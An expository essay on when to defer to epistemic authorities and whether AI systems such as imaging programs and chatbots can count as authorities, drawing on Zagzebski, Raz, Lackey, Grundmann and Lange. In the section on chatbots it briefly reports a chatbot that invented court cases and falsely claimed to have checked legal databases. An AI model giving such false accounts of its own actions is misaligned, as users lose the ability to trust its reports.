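# Deference to AI systems as authorities, and when to withdraw it

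## What it means to accept an authority with limits

People get most of their beliefs from other people or other sources. A patient with a chest infection takes the antibiotic a doctor prescribes, at the prescribed dose, without studying medicine first. Philosophers call this deference, which means accepting a claim or following a recommendation because a source gave it, without settling the matter oneself. People also defer to thermometers, maps and accountants, and in recent years to AI systems. Philosophers who work in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge, ask when deference is reasonable and what should end it.

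Suppose the same doctor now tells the patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. The example comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book on authority over belief started much of the current debate. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes it while criticising her. The patient should refuse, and nearly every patient would. Yet the doctor still has her degree and her years of good advice, and the patient knows no more pharmacology than he did last week. So his earlier acceptance must have had conditions, even if he never thought about them.

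### Authority as a relation

A medical licence belongs to a doctor wherever she goes. Epistemic authority, which is authority about what is the case, holds only between a source and a particular person. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, defines it with blanks to fill in. Slightly simplified:

A source is an epistemic authority for a person in a particular domain if it is in a much better position than that person to get the truth about that domain at the time.

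Jäger's account has another blank for the kind of good S is after, since one source may be best for correct answers and another for understanding. The good is truth unless another is specified.

We need to specify for whom a source is an authority, because the same source can be an authority for one person but not another. Parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, as Jäger notes, though they know no more algebra than most adults.

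A domain is the range of questions, inputs and conditions in which a source's methods are reliable. It is narrower than a subject such as medicine or astronomy. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this with an astronomer who can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing whether the comet is there on the night itself. Both questions are about the same object, but only the prediction calls for her methods. For a similar reason, a physician with a full set of scans cannot overrule a patient on whether the patient is in pain.

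The definition specifies a time because people's competence changes. Students can overtake their teachers. Ptolemy, another of Grundmann's examples, was an expert astronomer in antiquity but would not be one today with what he knew then. Jäger gives the example of a doctor whose advice used to be sound, who can stop being an authority for her patient without making the antibiotic she prescribed last week any worse.

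It is harder to decide whether authority depends on what the person believes about the source. Some philosophers hold that a source becomes an authority for someone as soon as that person takes it for one. This helps explain how people behave, but it also makes every successful charlatan an authority. Lackey raises a related worry about closed communities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may judge, as carefully as she can, that her elders are more likely to be right than she is, because she judges them using beliefs she got from them. Jäger prefers to require that the source really be in the better position, which the elders are not. He calls a source a recognised authority when it is in the better position and the person believes that it is. He concedes that his account does not help with the practical problem that people pick the wrong authorities, and a mistaken choice can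 feel just like a sound one to the person who made it.

The source also has to be considerably more reliable than the person. If it is right 80% of the time and she is right 78% of the time, Jäger writes, we would not normally call it an authority for her. He does not explain why, but there are at least three reasons. She could expect to gain only two correct answers per hundred questions by deferring. She would need to compare their records over several thousand questions to have any confidence that the source is better, because luck easily produces a gap that small. She will also often know something about the case that the source does not, and that knowledge can improve her accuracy by more than two percentage points. Jäger thinks the gap required depends on the domain, the purpose and the stakes. The gap can also be too wide, when a specialist is so far ahead that a layperson cannot follow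 the answer well enough to use it.

### Expertise, standing and command

Authority differs from expertise, though everyday speech treats them as the same. On Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger calls the most influential, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones. This compares the expert with the population at large, whereas authority depends on how a source compares with one particular person. Jäger borrows the example of a grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe. She knows little ichthyology, but she is an authority for the child because she knows far more about the subject than the child does. Conversely, an expert is not an authority for an equally good colleague. Jäger also offers a stricter definition, which requires an authority to be able and prepared to help. Under that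 definition, an expert who cannot explain anything to laypeople is not an authority for them.

Zagzebski and Law (2025) discuss another way to draw the line in *Think Interview*, where Zagzebski calls an expert "authority light". She sees an implied contract between an authority and the people who rely on it, which entitles them to complain when it is wrong and to expect an explanation, whereas a disappointed client of an expert simply goes elsewhere.

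Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, contrasts a status conception of expertise, on which an expert is anyone the public treats as one, with a reliability conception, on which an expert is someone with a real record of being right. Both conceptions pose a problem for the advice to defer to experts, because some people with the status are misinformed, biased or lying, and a layperson may be unable to identify the reliable people who deserve deference, though those with the status are easy to find. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, objects to a recent proposal by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik that nobody has expert authority unless the non-expert public appraises them as an expert. Reliability has to be the measure for deciding when to stop deferring, because if status were the measure, nobody could show that a famous source was undeserving while it remained famous.

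People can also obey someone without believing her. Practical authority is the standing to decide what others must do. A judge has it within her jurisdiction even if the parties think her ruling is wrong. Practical authority often goes together with authority over belief. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who can give orders because a town put her in charge, and the town chose her because she knows about fires. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out that an authority can give someone a reason to believe something only if she has such a reason herself, while a practical authority can create a sufficient reason to act where there wasn't one before. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, agrees that this is a real difference. A government can give every driver a reason to keep left by choosing that side of the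 road, but a doctor can't make a diagnosis true by announcing it.

### Borrowed knowledge

The philosopher Richard De George, from whom Jäger takes some of his vocabulary, described epistemic authority as substitutional, meaning that one person's knowledge substitutes for knowledge another person lacks. A patient relies on his doctor because he hasn't learned what she knows, though in principle he could go to medical school and learn it.

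De George concluded from this that an authority's saying something does not make it true. The doctor found out about the infection by examining the patient and learning what earlier trials had shown, and others could in principle do the same. Her claims therefore stay open to challenge, and a source whose claims nobody else could ever test would not be a legitimate authority. De George added that the person who defers must have some knowledge of his own, since otherwise his acceptance is blind, though even with that knowledge he still relies partly on trust.

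Testing an expert seems to require the knowledge that a layperson lacks. Worsnip reports a version of this argument from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen, in which checking a track record requires an independent way of knowing whether the expert's past statements were true, and anyone who has that hardly needs the expert. The comet example suggests that this difficulty is serious but can sometimes be overcome. A layperson who could never have calculated the orbit can still look for the comet on the right night. Many domains have some results that laypeople can see for themselves, such as whether a bridge stands, rain arrives or an infection clears (though infections also clear by themselves, so one recovery proves little). In other domains the results take decades to appear, or never do, and laypeople have to rely on the checks that specialists make on one another.

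### Raz's service conception

The most influential theory of what makes authority legitimate comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it with governments and laws in mind. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities gain legitimacy by helping people do what they already had reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out the conditions for this, which the prescription illustrates even though a doctor, unlike a government, advises rather than commands.

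The basic test of an authority, known as the normal justification thesis, is whether a person comes closer to doing what she has reason to do by following the authority than by working the matter out herself. The patient has reason to get well and to avoid being poisoned by the treatment, and he will do better at both by taking the doctor's dose than by guessing his own.

The dependence thesis requires an authority to reach its directives by weighing the reasons that already apply to the person. A doctor who chooses a drug for the manufacturer's bonus, rather than because it suits the patient's condition, fails this requirement even if the drug happens to work.

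According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's directive replaces the person's own reasons on the question instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz analyses a duty to obey as a reason to do the thing combined with a reason not to act on considerations against it. In an example of Zagzebski's that Lackey retells, a driver who treats the law as an authority stops at a red light without weighing it against being late, though he still knows he is late. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's word should work this way on beliefs, and Lackey is among those who would weigh it with the rest of the evidence.

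Finally, the independence condition puts some questions outside any authority's reach, because on those questions it matters more that a person decide for herself than that she decide correctly. Raz is thinking of the projects, commitments and relationships through which people shape their own lives. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than her clients would and still have no authority over whom they marry. Likewise, a doctor may know which treatment offers the longest life, but it is still up to the patient whether to spend his last months in treatment.

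Zagzebski extended the theory from action to belief. In her version, people are right to treat someone else's belief as authoritative when they conscientiously judge that doing so will bring them more truth and less error than figuring the matter out alone. In a second version, the test is whether the belief would survive their own later reflection. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, identifies a further condition modelled on Raz, called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. This describes deference accurately and also shows why it can be dangerous. A patient who would accept anything the doctor said has no reason to balk at 4,000 pills.

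Raz thought that people can follow an authority without giving up their own judgment. He compared following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device, where a person's own judgment leads her to rely on the advice or device. He later added that people must be able to know which authorities are legitimate.

### Intelligent and blind acceptance

Two patients can take the same tablet on the same doctor's word, one intelligently and the other blindly. They act the same way, but the intelligent patient has a reason to think the doctor is reliable and a rough idea of what she is reliable about. He also expects her to be wrong sometimes and is ready to stop following her advice. All of this follows from the definitions and theses above.

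If deference is reasonable only where the source does better than the person would alone, then the person needs some reason to think that it does. For a doctor, the reason can be modest, such as a licence, a run of past cures, or a pharmacist who would object to an obviously wrong prescription. Zagzebski says in the interview with Law that her trust in authorities rests on trust in herself, in her own ability to tell when someone else knows better. But at least part of the reason has to come from outside the source. The members of Lackey's closed communities have many reasons to trust their elders, but they got all of those reasons from the elders.

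Knowing the domain matters because a good record on one range of questions is weak evidence of reliability on another. The patient should know that skill with infections does not carry over to his tax return or, less obviously, to questions of value, though he does not have to know exactly where the domain ends. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to balance that risk against the disruption of a child's education.

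Suppose a doctor's diagnoses are right 95% of the time and her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that twenty diagnoses in a row are all correct is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. A patient who stays with her long enough will almost certainly meet a mistake. He would be wrong to conclude from it that she was never an authority, or to treat any single diagnosis as certain. Zagzebski adds that because everybody makes mistakes, experts who never admit to one make her fear that she cannot trust them on anything.

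Because Jäger defines authority relative to a time, accepting an authority includes being ready to withdraw that acceptance. A source that was in the better position may no longer be in it, and Grundmann quotes Zagzebski as conceding that the judgment that someone is an authority "can be withdrawn". The patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour is an easy case. He would have to swallow more than one a second, day and night, so he can reject the instruction without knowing any medicine.

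The strangeness of a claim is a poor guide to whether to stop trusting its source, though. Grundmann asks his readers to imagine a rope that fits tightly around the equator. If the rope were 12 metres longer, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people guess next to nothing. A circumference is 2π times the radius, so adding 12 metres to the circumference adds 12/(2π) metres to the radius, whatever the size of the planet. Anyone who stopped trusting a mathematics teacher for saying so would lose a good authority over a true statement. A person who is ready to withdraw deference therefore needs some idea of what would count against the source, beyond her own surprise. She also needs other evidence to fall back on. Lackey warns that people who have relied entirely on one authority for a question, and ignored the other evidence, have very little left if they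 reject that authority.

### From calculators to language models

An authority can be an instrument as well as a person. Baril reports that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS units as authorities, and the normal justification thesis explains why, since a driver can do better by following a GPS route than by guessing. Zagzebski thinks an instrument's authority is weaker than a person's because there is no trust between the instrument and its user. Jäger suggests that instruments get their authority from people, since they are products of human inquiry.

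Some automated systems make it much easier than others for a user to accept their output intelligently. A pocket calculator makes it easy because it only does arithmetic, up to a certain number of digits, and its rare failures tend to be obvious. One of Grundmann's examples of an outrageous judgment is a calculator displaying 2+2=5, and few people would keep using that calculator.

A narrow classifier sorts one kind of input into fixed categories, such as photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. Its domain depends on the images its developers trained it on, including the skin tones, cameras and lighting involved. A user sees none of this, and the program may label even a photograph of a carpet harmless or suspicious.

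Driver assistance is software that steers or brakes while the driver keeps watch. Relying on it means giving up some control of the car, not just believing the software, and the driver may have only a second or two to take that control back.

Of these, a general-purpose language model has the limits that are hardest to identify. It is trained on very large amounts of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject. It may be far better than its user on one question and worse on the next, and it can answer both in the same confident prose.

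## Whether an AI system can be an authority, and how much its word should count

A program that finds tumours on scans does not believe that a patient has cancer, and no medical board can discipline it for a wrong answer. Some philosophers conclude that it cannot be an epistemic authority. Others think it can, because an authority only has to be right more often than the person relying on it, and the program may be right more often than the radiologist who uses it. If they are correct, the radiologist needs to know what to do with her own opinion once she has seen the program's output.

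### Reliability without belief

The standard argument against artificial authorities is that knowing and understanding both require beliefs, which language models don't have. An authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice does, so language models cannot be authorities.

According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald noticed that people rely on language models much as novices rely on experts. Someone struck by this similarity can still deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs after all, or change the account of authority. Hauswald chooses the last option. In his version, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indications of truth that are strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest. The outputs are fit for this if they are reliably connected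 to the truth, a standard that either a barometer or a person could meet.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also argues from reliability and function. Some AI systems already give people the kind of advice they used to get from experts, and some make fewer errors than experts in particular applications. The gap between such a system and its user resembles the gap between an expert and a layperson. Users often cannot follow the system's reasoning, just as patients cannot follow a specialist's.

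Lange's argument depends mostly on accuracy. Using a system as one would use an expert shows only that people treat it as one, and the comparison with specialists shows only that a system can be opaque and still be an authority. Lange also argues that we should reject any theory on which authorities need beliefs, because it is so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities. An opponent could instead start from the premise that authorities need beliefs and conclude that people who treat AI systems as authorities are mistaken.

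Two cases from Lackey suggest that belief matters less than the opponent thinks. A very modest doctor doubts herself too much to believe her own diagnoses, but the diagnoses she gives her patients are nearly always right. A creationist teacher does not believe that humans evolved, but she reliably teaches her pupils that they did. These cases show that a source can pass on the truth without believing the particular claim. But both women have minds, and the doctor presumably understands a lot of medicine, so the cases leave open whether a source can do without understanding.

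### Understanding and method

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an AI system cannot be an authority, at least in the sense of an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower. Understanding, in their sense, involves recognising that something is true, appreciating why that matters, and being able to act on it. They argue that AI systems can do none of these, however accurate their predictions. According to *New Publication*, a notice about the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI systems at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

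They propose instead that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. This account fits a patient, who usually relies on a radiologist and her software together. It is less useful to the radiologist, who is part of the hybrid and may disagree with the software. It also offers little to someone who is alone and asking a chatbot about a subject he doesn't understand.

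Another objection concerns how AI systems reach their answers. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, thinks of an authority as someone who gives other people access to a practice of inquiry that they lack the expertise to take part in. A doctor has authority because she has mastered a good method of finding things out. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, apply this account to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They argue that medical researchers form hypotheses about causes and test them, whereas machine learning finds correlations that may hold only in the setting the data came from. They conclude that as long as medicine aims to explain why something is so, and not just establish that it is so, AI should be a tool under the authority of medical practice, like the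 stethoscope and the MRI scanner. The question is somewhat urgent because the British body that assesses treatments has approved a system for detecting skin cancer that can also work autonomously.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou consider a counterexample from Alex London. Doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works, so they already accept accurate results without an explanation. They reply that medicine treats such gaps as problems and tries to close them, for example with randomised controlled trials.

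But a randomised trial of lithium shows that the drug works without showing how. A hospital could run the same kind of trial on a diagnostic program by randomly assigning patients to doctors with or without the program and comparing how the patients fare. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves say that evidence-based medicine ranks such trials highest as evidence and reasoning about mechanisms lowest. A program that did well in them would therefore meet medicine's own standard, even if nobody could explain its individual outputs. Their argument gives medical practice a good claim to decide which systems doctors should rely on, and for what, but it does not show that a doctor reading a particular scan is a better guide than the program.

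### Responsibility

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot assert anything, and so cannot be sources of testimony, because nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending the claim and acting in line with it. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, so she has not really asserted anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs give people no reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for them. Mizrahi likewise argues that a system nobody can hold accountable does not deserve the respect people owe to authorities.

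Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems too strong. A smoke alarm can't make commitments, but its noise is an excellent reason to leave the building. They could answer that the manufacturer and the installer take responsibility for the alarm. That helps explain why people trust an alarm they have never tested, but the alarm would still go off when there was smoke if the manufacturer went bankrupt and the installer died. Responsibility gives people a motive to make a source reliable, and gives users someone to complain to when it isn't, but a source can be reliable without it. If nobody accepts responsibility for an AI system's output, the user lacks one of the usual reasons to expect it to be right and needs to find others.

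### Instruments that learn

If an AI system is not an expert, it might be a scientific instrument. Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

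Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes a change in instruments that makes this plausible. A traditional instrument turns what it detects into a measurement by a fixed rule that scientists chose for physical reasons. For example, mercury expands by a known amount per degree, so the height of the column in a thermometer gives the temperature. Many instruments in current science instead learn the rule from data, which affects how far people can trust them. We know from physics that a mercury thermometer will stop working below about −39°C, because mercury freezes there. There is usually no comparable theory of where a learned rule will stop working.

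Duede, who writes about deep learning in science, argues that neither the past success of deep learning in general nor a particular model's success on unseen data can justify believing that the model is reliable. This seems too strict for new cases that closely resemble the test cases. A model that was right on 9,500 of 10,000 scans from one hospital will probably do well on the next scan from that hospital. The argument is more persuasive for cases that differ from the test cases in ways nobody has examined.

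Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, argues against redefining such concepts for AI, because new definitions do little to solve practical problems, such as deciding which of several AI systems to trust. It recommends modeling a system as if it were a human witness, the way scientists reason with analogies, without claiming that it is one.

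These arguments don't rule out that something without beliefs or responsibility could be in a much better position than a person to get the truth. They do suggest that this is harder to establish for an AI system, because some of the usual evidence is missing. Lange himself thinks that few current systems qualify. He would require sustained accuracy in the system's domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when it is failing. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to second-guess odd results.

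### Why chatbots are a hard case

People have several ordinary ways of deciding whether to believe a claim they find online. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five and argues that each works badly for claims made by chatbots.

Magnus thinks that a chatbot cannot be an established authority, because it produces text without concern for whether the text is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk bullshit, to distinguish it from lying, which requires some attention to the truth. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access.

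Style is not much of a clue to whether a chatbot is correct. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot trained on physicists' writing picks up their style whether or not its content is correct.

The content of an answer can itself be implausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names don't match. But Magnus argues that even a plausible answer deserves less trust when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person, because people usually indicate when they are guessing.

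Readers can check a source on the part of a subject they already know and then trust it on the rest. This works for human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But in Magnus's test, ChatGPT described a well-known argument quite well and then got a closely related thesis badly wrong.

Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. If the reader is going to consult traditional sources as well, he sees no reason to consult the chatbot.

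Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. A system that retrieves a court decision and links to it lets the reader check the source, which the lawyers' chatbot did not. Magnus also claims that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for truth, but a source without that concern can still be right nearly all the time, as a calculator is. Mizrahi uses the same premise as Magnus, and Hauswald replied to Mizrahi in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?"

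Magnus argues more convincingly that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability. Any such figure would vary with the topic, the wording of the question, and the version of the model, which its developers may have changed since the user last asked. So users often cannot tell in which domain a chatbot is an authority for them, or whether it still is one after the latest update.

### The track-record argument

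Suppose a system is more reliable than its user on some range of questions, and she knows it. She still has her own opinion and reasons for it. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that when two equally experienced physicians disagree, they explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's mistakes. But it is unclear how much an algorithm's suggestion should count when a physician disagrees with it.

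On the pre-emption view, which applies Raz's pre-emption thesis to beliefs, an algorithm's suggestion should replace a physician's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the suggestion is a strong reason that she should weigh with her other reasons.

The best-known argument for pre-emption comes from Raz. Suppose I am wrong more often than some authority on a range of questions. Each time, I make up my own mind and then, if we disagree, give the authority's side some extra weight. When the extra weight changes my mind, I will make mistakes only as often as the authority does, but when it doesn't, I will still make more. So I can match the authority's record only by letting its judgment replace mine every time.

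Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, predicting green about 75% of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

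We can work out what happens with an AI system. Suppose that it answers yes/no questions and is right 90% of the time, while its user is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to be wrong when the user is. In 100 typical cases:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 63 | 27 |
| **System wrong** | 7 | 3 |

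The user and the system disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of them (79%). If the user always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrides the system in a random fifth of their disagreements, she loses 5.4 correct answers and gains 1.4, which brings her down to 86%.

Overriding the system leads to more errors than Raz's argument implies. The user is right 70% of the time overall, but only 21% of the time when she disagrees with the system (7 cases in 34). If she cannot tell in which disagreements she is right, she should defer in all of them.

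She may have a way to tell, though. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on some cases, perhaps those involving a rare condition she has studied for years, while the system is still right 90% of the time. They disagree on 14% of those cases, and the system is right in only 32% of the disagreements, so she should follow her own judgment there. In general, if their errors are independent, she does better by overriding the system exactly when she is more reliable than it is on that kind of case.

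This supports the opponents of pre-emption, but only slightly. If such cases make up a tenth of the total, following her own judgment on them raises her overall accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. She also has to identify these cases correctly. If she thinks she is 95% reliable on a case but is really 70% reliable, overriding the system lowers her chance of being right by 20 percentage points instead of raising it by 5. Overriding the system therefore improves her accuracy only if she is right about her own special competence more than four times in five.

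The example supports the total evidence view in another way. Even if the user should always give the system's answer, she can use her own opinion to judge how confident to be in it. The system is right in 63 of the 66 cases (95%) where she agrees with it, but in only 79% of the cases where she disagrees. A radiologist who can order a second scan would do well to order it when she disagrees with the program, and she would have no reason to treat those cases differently if her opinion counted for nothing.

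### Experts as advisers

Lackey rejects both the pre-emption view and the track-record argument. She thinks we should always treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh. In a trial, for example, each side calls its own expert witnesses, and the jurors weigh their testimony along with everything else they hear. If an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasons, the jurors would have little to do, and they would have no way to choose between two experts who contradicted each other.

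One of Lackey's complaints about the track-record argument is that it doesn't require anyone to set her own reasons aside. She can match the rats' success rate by giving the authority's view enough weight that it always outweighs her own reasons. The 90/70 example supports Lackey. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the system's answer and 7 to 3 in favour of the user's, and weighing one against the other gives 27 to 7 for the system. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will therefore go with the system every time.

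The best reply is that people are often bad at weighing an authority's judgment against their own reasons. Lackey herself describes a case where this matters, in which someone who is poor at noticing sexism has a colleague who is excellent at it. If he combines her judgment with his own reasons, he will weigh them using the same faulty sense of what is sexist, so he would do better to take her word for it.

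Lackey also points out that Raz and Zagzebski would let people reject an authority's claim when it is outrageous. She says this amounts to telling people to always follow an authority unless they have strong evidence against it, which is just what someone who weighs evidence does. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski cannot consistently tell people to set their own evidence aside and also let them use it to reject outrageous claims. He would let people reject such claims only on grounds from outside the authority's domain.

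Lackey also argues that some policies would beat always deferring, such as deferring except when one is certain that the authority is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. These policies work only if the person's certainty or doubt is a good guide, and Grundmann has evidence that it often isn't. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door, with no car behind it, and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in several studies about 85% of people didn't switch. Many people find the correct answer absurd, so a policy of deferring except when the expert seems clearly wrong would leave them with the wrong one. In the 90/70 example, the user would gain by acting on her certainty only if she were right more than 90% of the time when she felt certain.

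On the adviser model, an authority must be more than accurate. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so in passing. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know the diagnosis but still shouldn't flatly assert it as his doctor, because she can't answer any questions about it. A program that outputs only the word "malignant" can never answer such questions, so it can't advise anyone, though its output may be strong evidence.

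Lackey says that when we can't tell which expert is more reliable, we can still tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. Choosing an expert this way is reasonable with people but risky with chatbots. A language model can answer questions for as long as the user likes, but, as Magnus points out, it can explain a false answer as clearly as a true one. Users who chose an AI system by the quality of its explanations might choose the most persuasive one, and they would need test results or some other outside check to know whether it was also the most accurate.

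### Grundmann's argument for pre-emption

Grundmann defends pre-emption without relying on track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, two events are not always either simultaneous or not. Everything in her experience tells her otherwise. Grundmann thinks that she should give her experience no weight at all, and his argument has two premises:

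1. If a layperson weighs the evidence that an expert has already considered together with the expert's judgment, she will end up with a different judgment from the expert's.
2. If her judgment differs from the expert's under these conditions, it is most likely irrational.

It follows that if she weighs that evidence together with the expert's judgment, her own judgment will most likely be irrational.

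The first premise makes most sense for degrees of confidence. If the expert is 99% sure of something and Sara adds her own doubts, she might end up 90% sure. Grundmann supports the second premise by listing ways she could have reached 90%. She may have counted some evidence twice, since the expert had already allowed for it. She may have used evidence that the expert would recognise as irrelevant or false, or she may have weighed the evidence wrongly.

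Grundmann restricts the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside the domain, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

Grundmann explains the effect on Sara's reasons in terms of defeaters, which are reasons that remove the support for a belief. A rebutting defeater counts against the belief itself, while an undercutting defeater discredits its source. For example, if some objects look red to Fred and a colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Grundmann thinks that an expert's judgment undercuts a layperson's own reasons in the same way. He admits that when someone has only weak evidence that a source is an expert, the source's word may undercut her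 reasons only partially.

Someone who prefers to weigh evidence can accept much of this. If Sara knows that Einstein has already taken her everyday experience into account, she should give it no extra weight, and she will not end up with a different judgment. The first premise is true only of people who weigh the evidence wrongly, though that may well be most people. In the cases that Grundmann's conditions cover, the two views recommend the same belief, and the choice between them depends on whether people will reliably give their own reasons no weight when they should.

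Grundmann says that cases outside his conditions are atypical. That is fair for human experts, who have usually considered whatever a layperson has, but much less plausible for narrow AI systems. An imaging program may have received only the image, while the radiologist knows that an operation last year left the patient with a scar in the same place. Under Grundmann's own rule, the program's output does not pre-empt her knowledge of the operation. With a language model, she can type in what she knows and ask again, and the model may then take it into account.

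Grundmann's view also conflicts with the 90/70 example on what a user learns when she and the expert agree. In the example, agreement raises the chance of being right from 90% to 95%, because the user's errors are independent of the system's. Grundmann thinks a layperson who agrees with an expert should still rely only on the expert, since she may have got the right answer by luck. Her agreement adds nothing if the expert already has all her evidence and has assessed it perfectly, but it does add something if the expert sometimes makes mistakes and she makes hers on different cases.

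### Objections to pre-emption by AI

Lange thinks that the familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. The first is that authorities can overlook reasons that a non-expert has. Lange fears that users who can see how often a system is right, but not how it works, will assume it has already taken their reasons into account. They would then defer when they should speak up, and do worse than with a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to spot.

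A user who defers to an AI system may ignore reasons that the system didn't take into account. This risk is real, but it comes from misapplying the pre-emption view, which leaves those reasons in force. The total evidence view can be misapplied with the same result, because a user who thinks that a system is infallible will give its output so much weight that those reasons make no difference. The remedy in both cases is to tell users what the system takes as input.

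The second objection extends Lackey's worry about closed communities to AI systems, which can influence what people see and read without their noticing. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs people use to recognise failing experts, such as hesitation, self-doubt and reasoning that others can follow.

Someone whose evidence all comes from one AI system will weigh it and agree with the system, so weighing evidence doesn't solve this problem. Evidence from elsewhere helps, and AI systems are in one respect easier to test than people. An evaluator can give a program 10,000 cases with known answers, or ask it the same question 50 times in different words, which is more testing than any human specialist would accept. Systems also sometimes make errors that are visible in their own answers, as when ChatGPT named Popper as one of the people behind the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. But few users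 will run tests themselves, so Lange's point still applies to anyone without access to other people's results.

Lange's third objection is that pre-emption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief and, with an opaque system, gives them nothing in return. A human expert can usually reconstruct some of her reasoning for a colleague. But a doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features of the image mattered, and stops thinking through the case herself, depends on the program without understanding the case. Lange worries that experts who do this for long enough will lose the skills they need to notice the program's mistakes.

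Grundmann has a good answer to part of this. Pre-empted reasons lose their force, but people still have them and can think about them. He recommends following the expert first and trying to understand later, by working through one's own reasons as an exercise and seeing whether they lead to the expert's answer. Once they regularly do, the layperson has become an expert herself. A trainee could do this even with a program that gives no explanations, by writing down her own diagnosis of each scan and comparing it with the output. This would take time, though, and a doctor who has already accepted the program's diagnosis has little immediate reason to do it. A doctor whose opinion could still affect the outcome has more reason to form one carefully, so the total evidence view handles this objection better.

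Lange's own proposal is a version of that view. He argues that the system's output should be a contributory reason, which the user adds to her other reasons instead of replacing them. He would have users defer strongly by default to a system with an established advantage, and withhold or reconsider deference under four conditions, including when the user has evidence the system plausibly didn't use. This is very close to what Grundmann recommends. Both would have the radiologist defer on an ordinary scan, but would let her use what she knows about the operation.

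Grundmann and Lange still differ over how much the radiologist's own reading should count when the program has processed the same image. Grundmann thinks it should count for nothing, provided his conditions hold, while Lange thinks it can still count for something. The arithmetic supports Lange if the program and the radiologist tend to make different mistakes. There is some reason to expect that they do, since, as Kerasidou and Kerasidou note, clinicians and learning algorithms have different training and reach their conclusions in different ways. A hospital can measure how different their mistakes are. If the two nearly always fail on the same scans, the radiologist's agreement with the program should not reassure anyone. If they fail on different scans, her disagreement will seldom justify overruling the program, but it is a good reason to get a second reading.

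## What a system's domain is and how a system can exceed it

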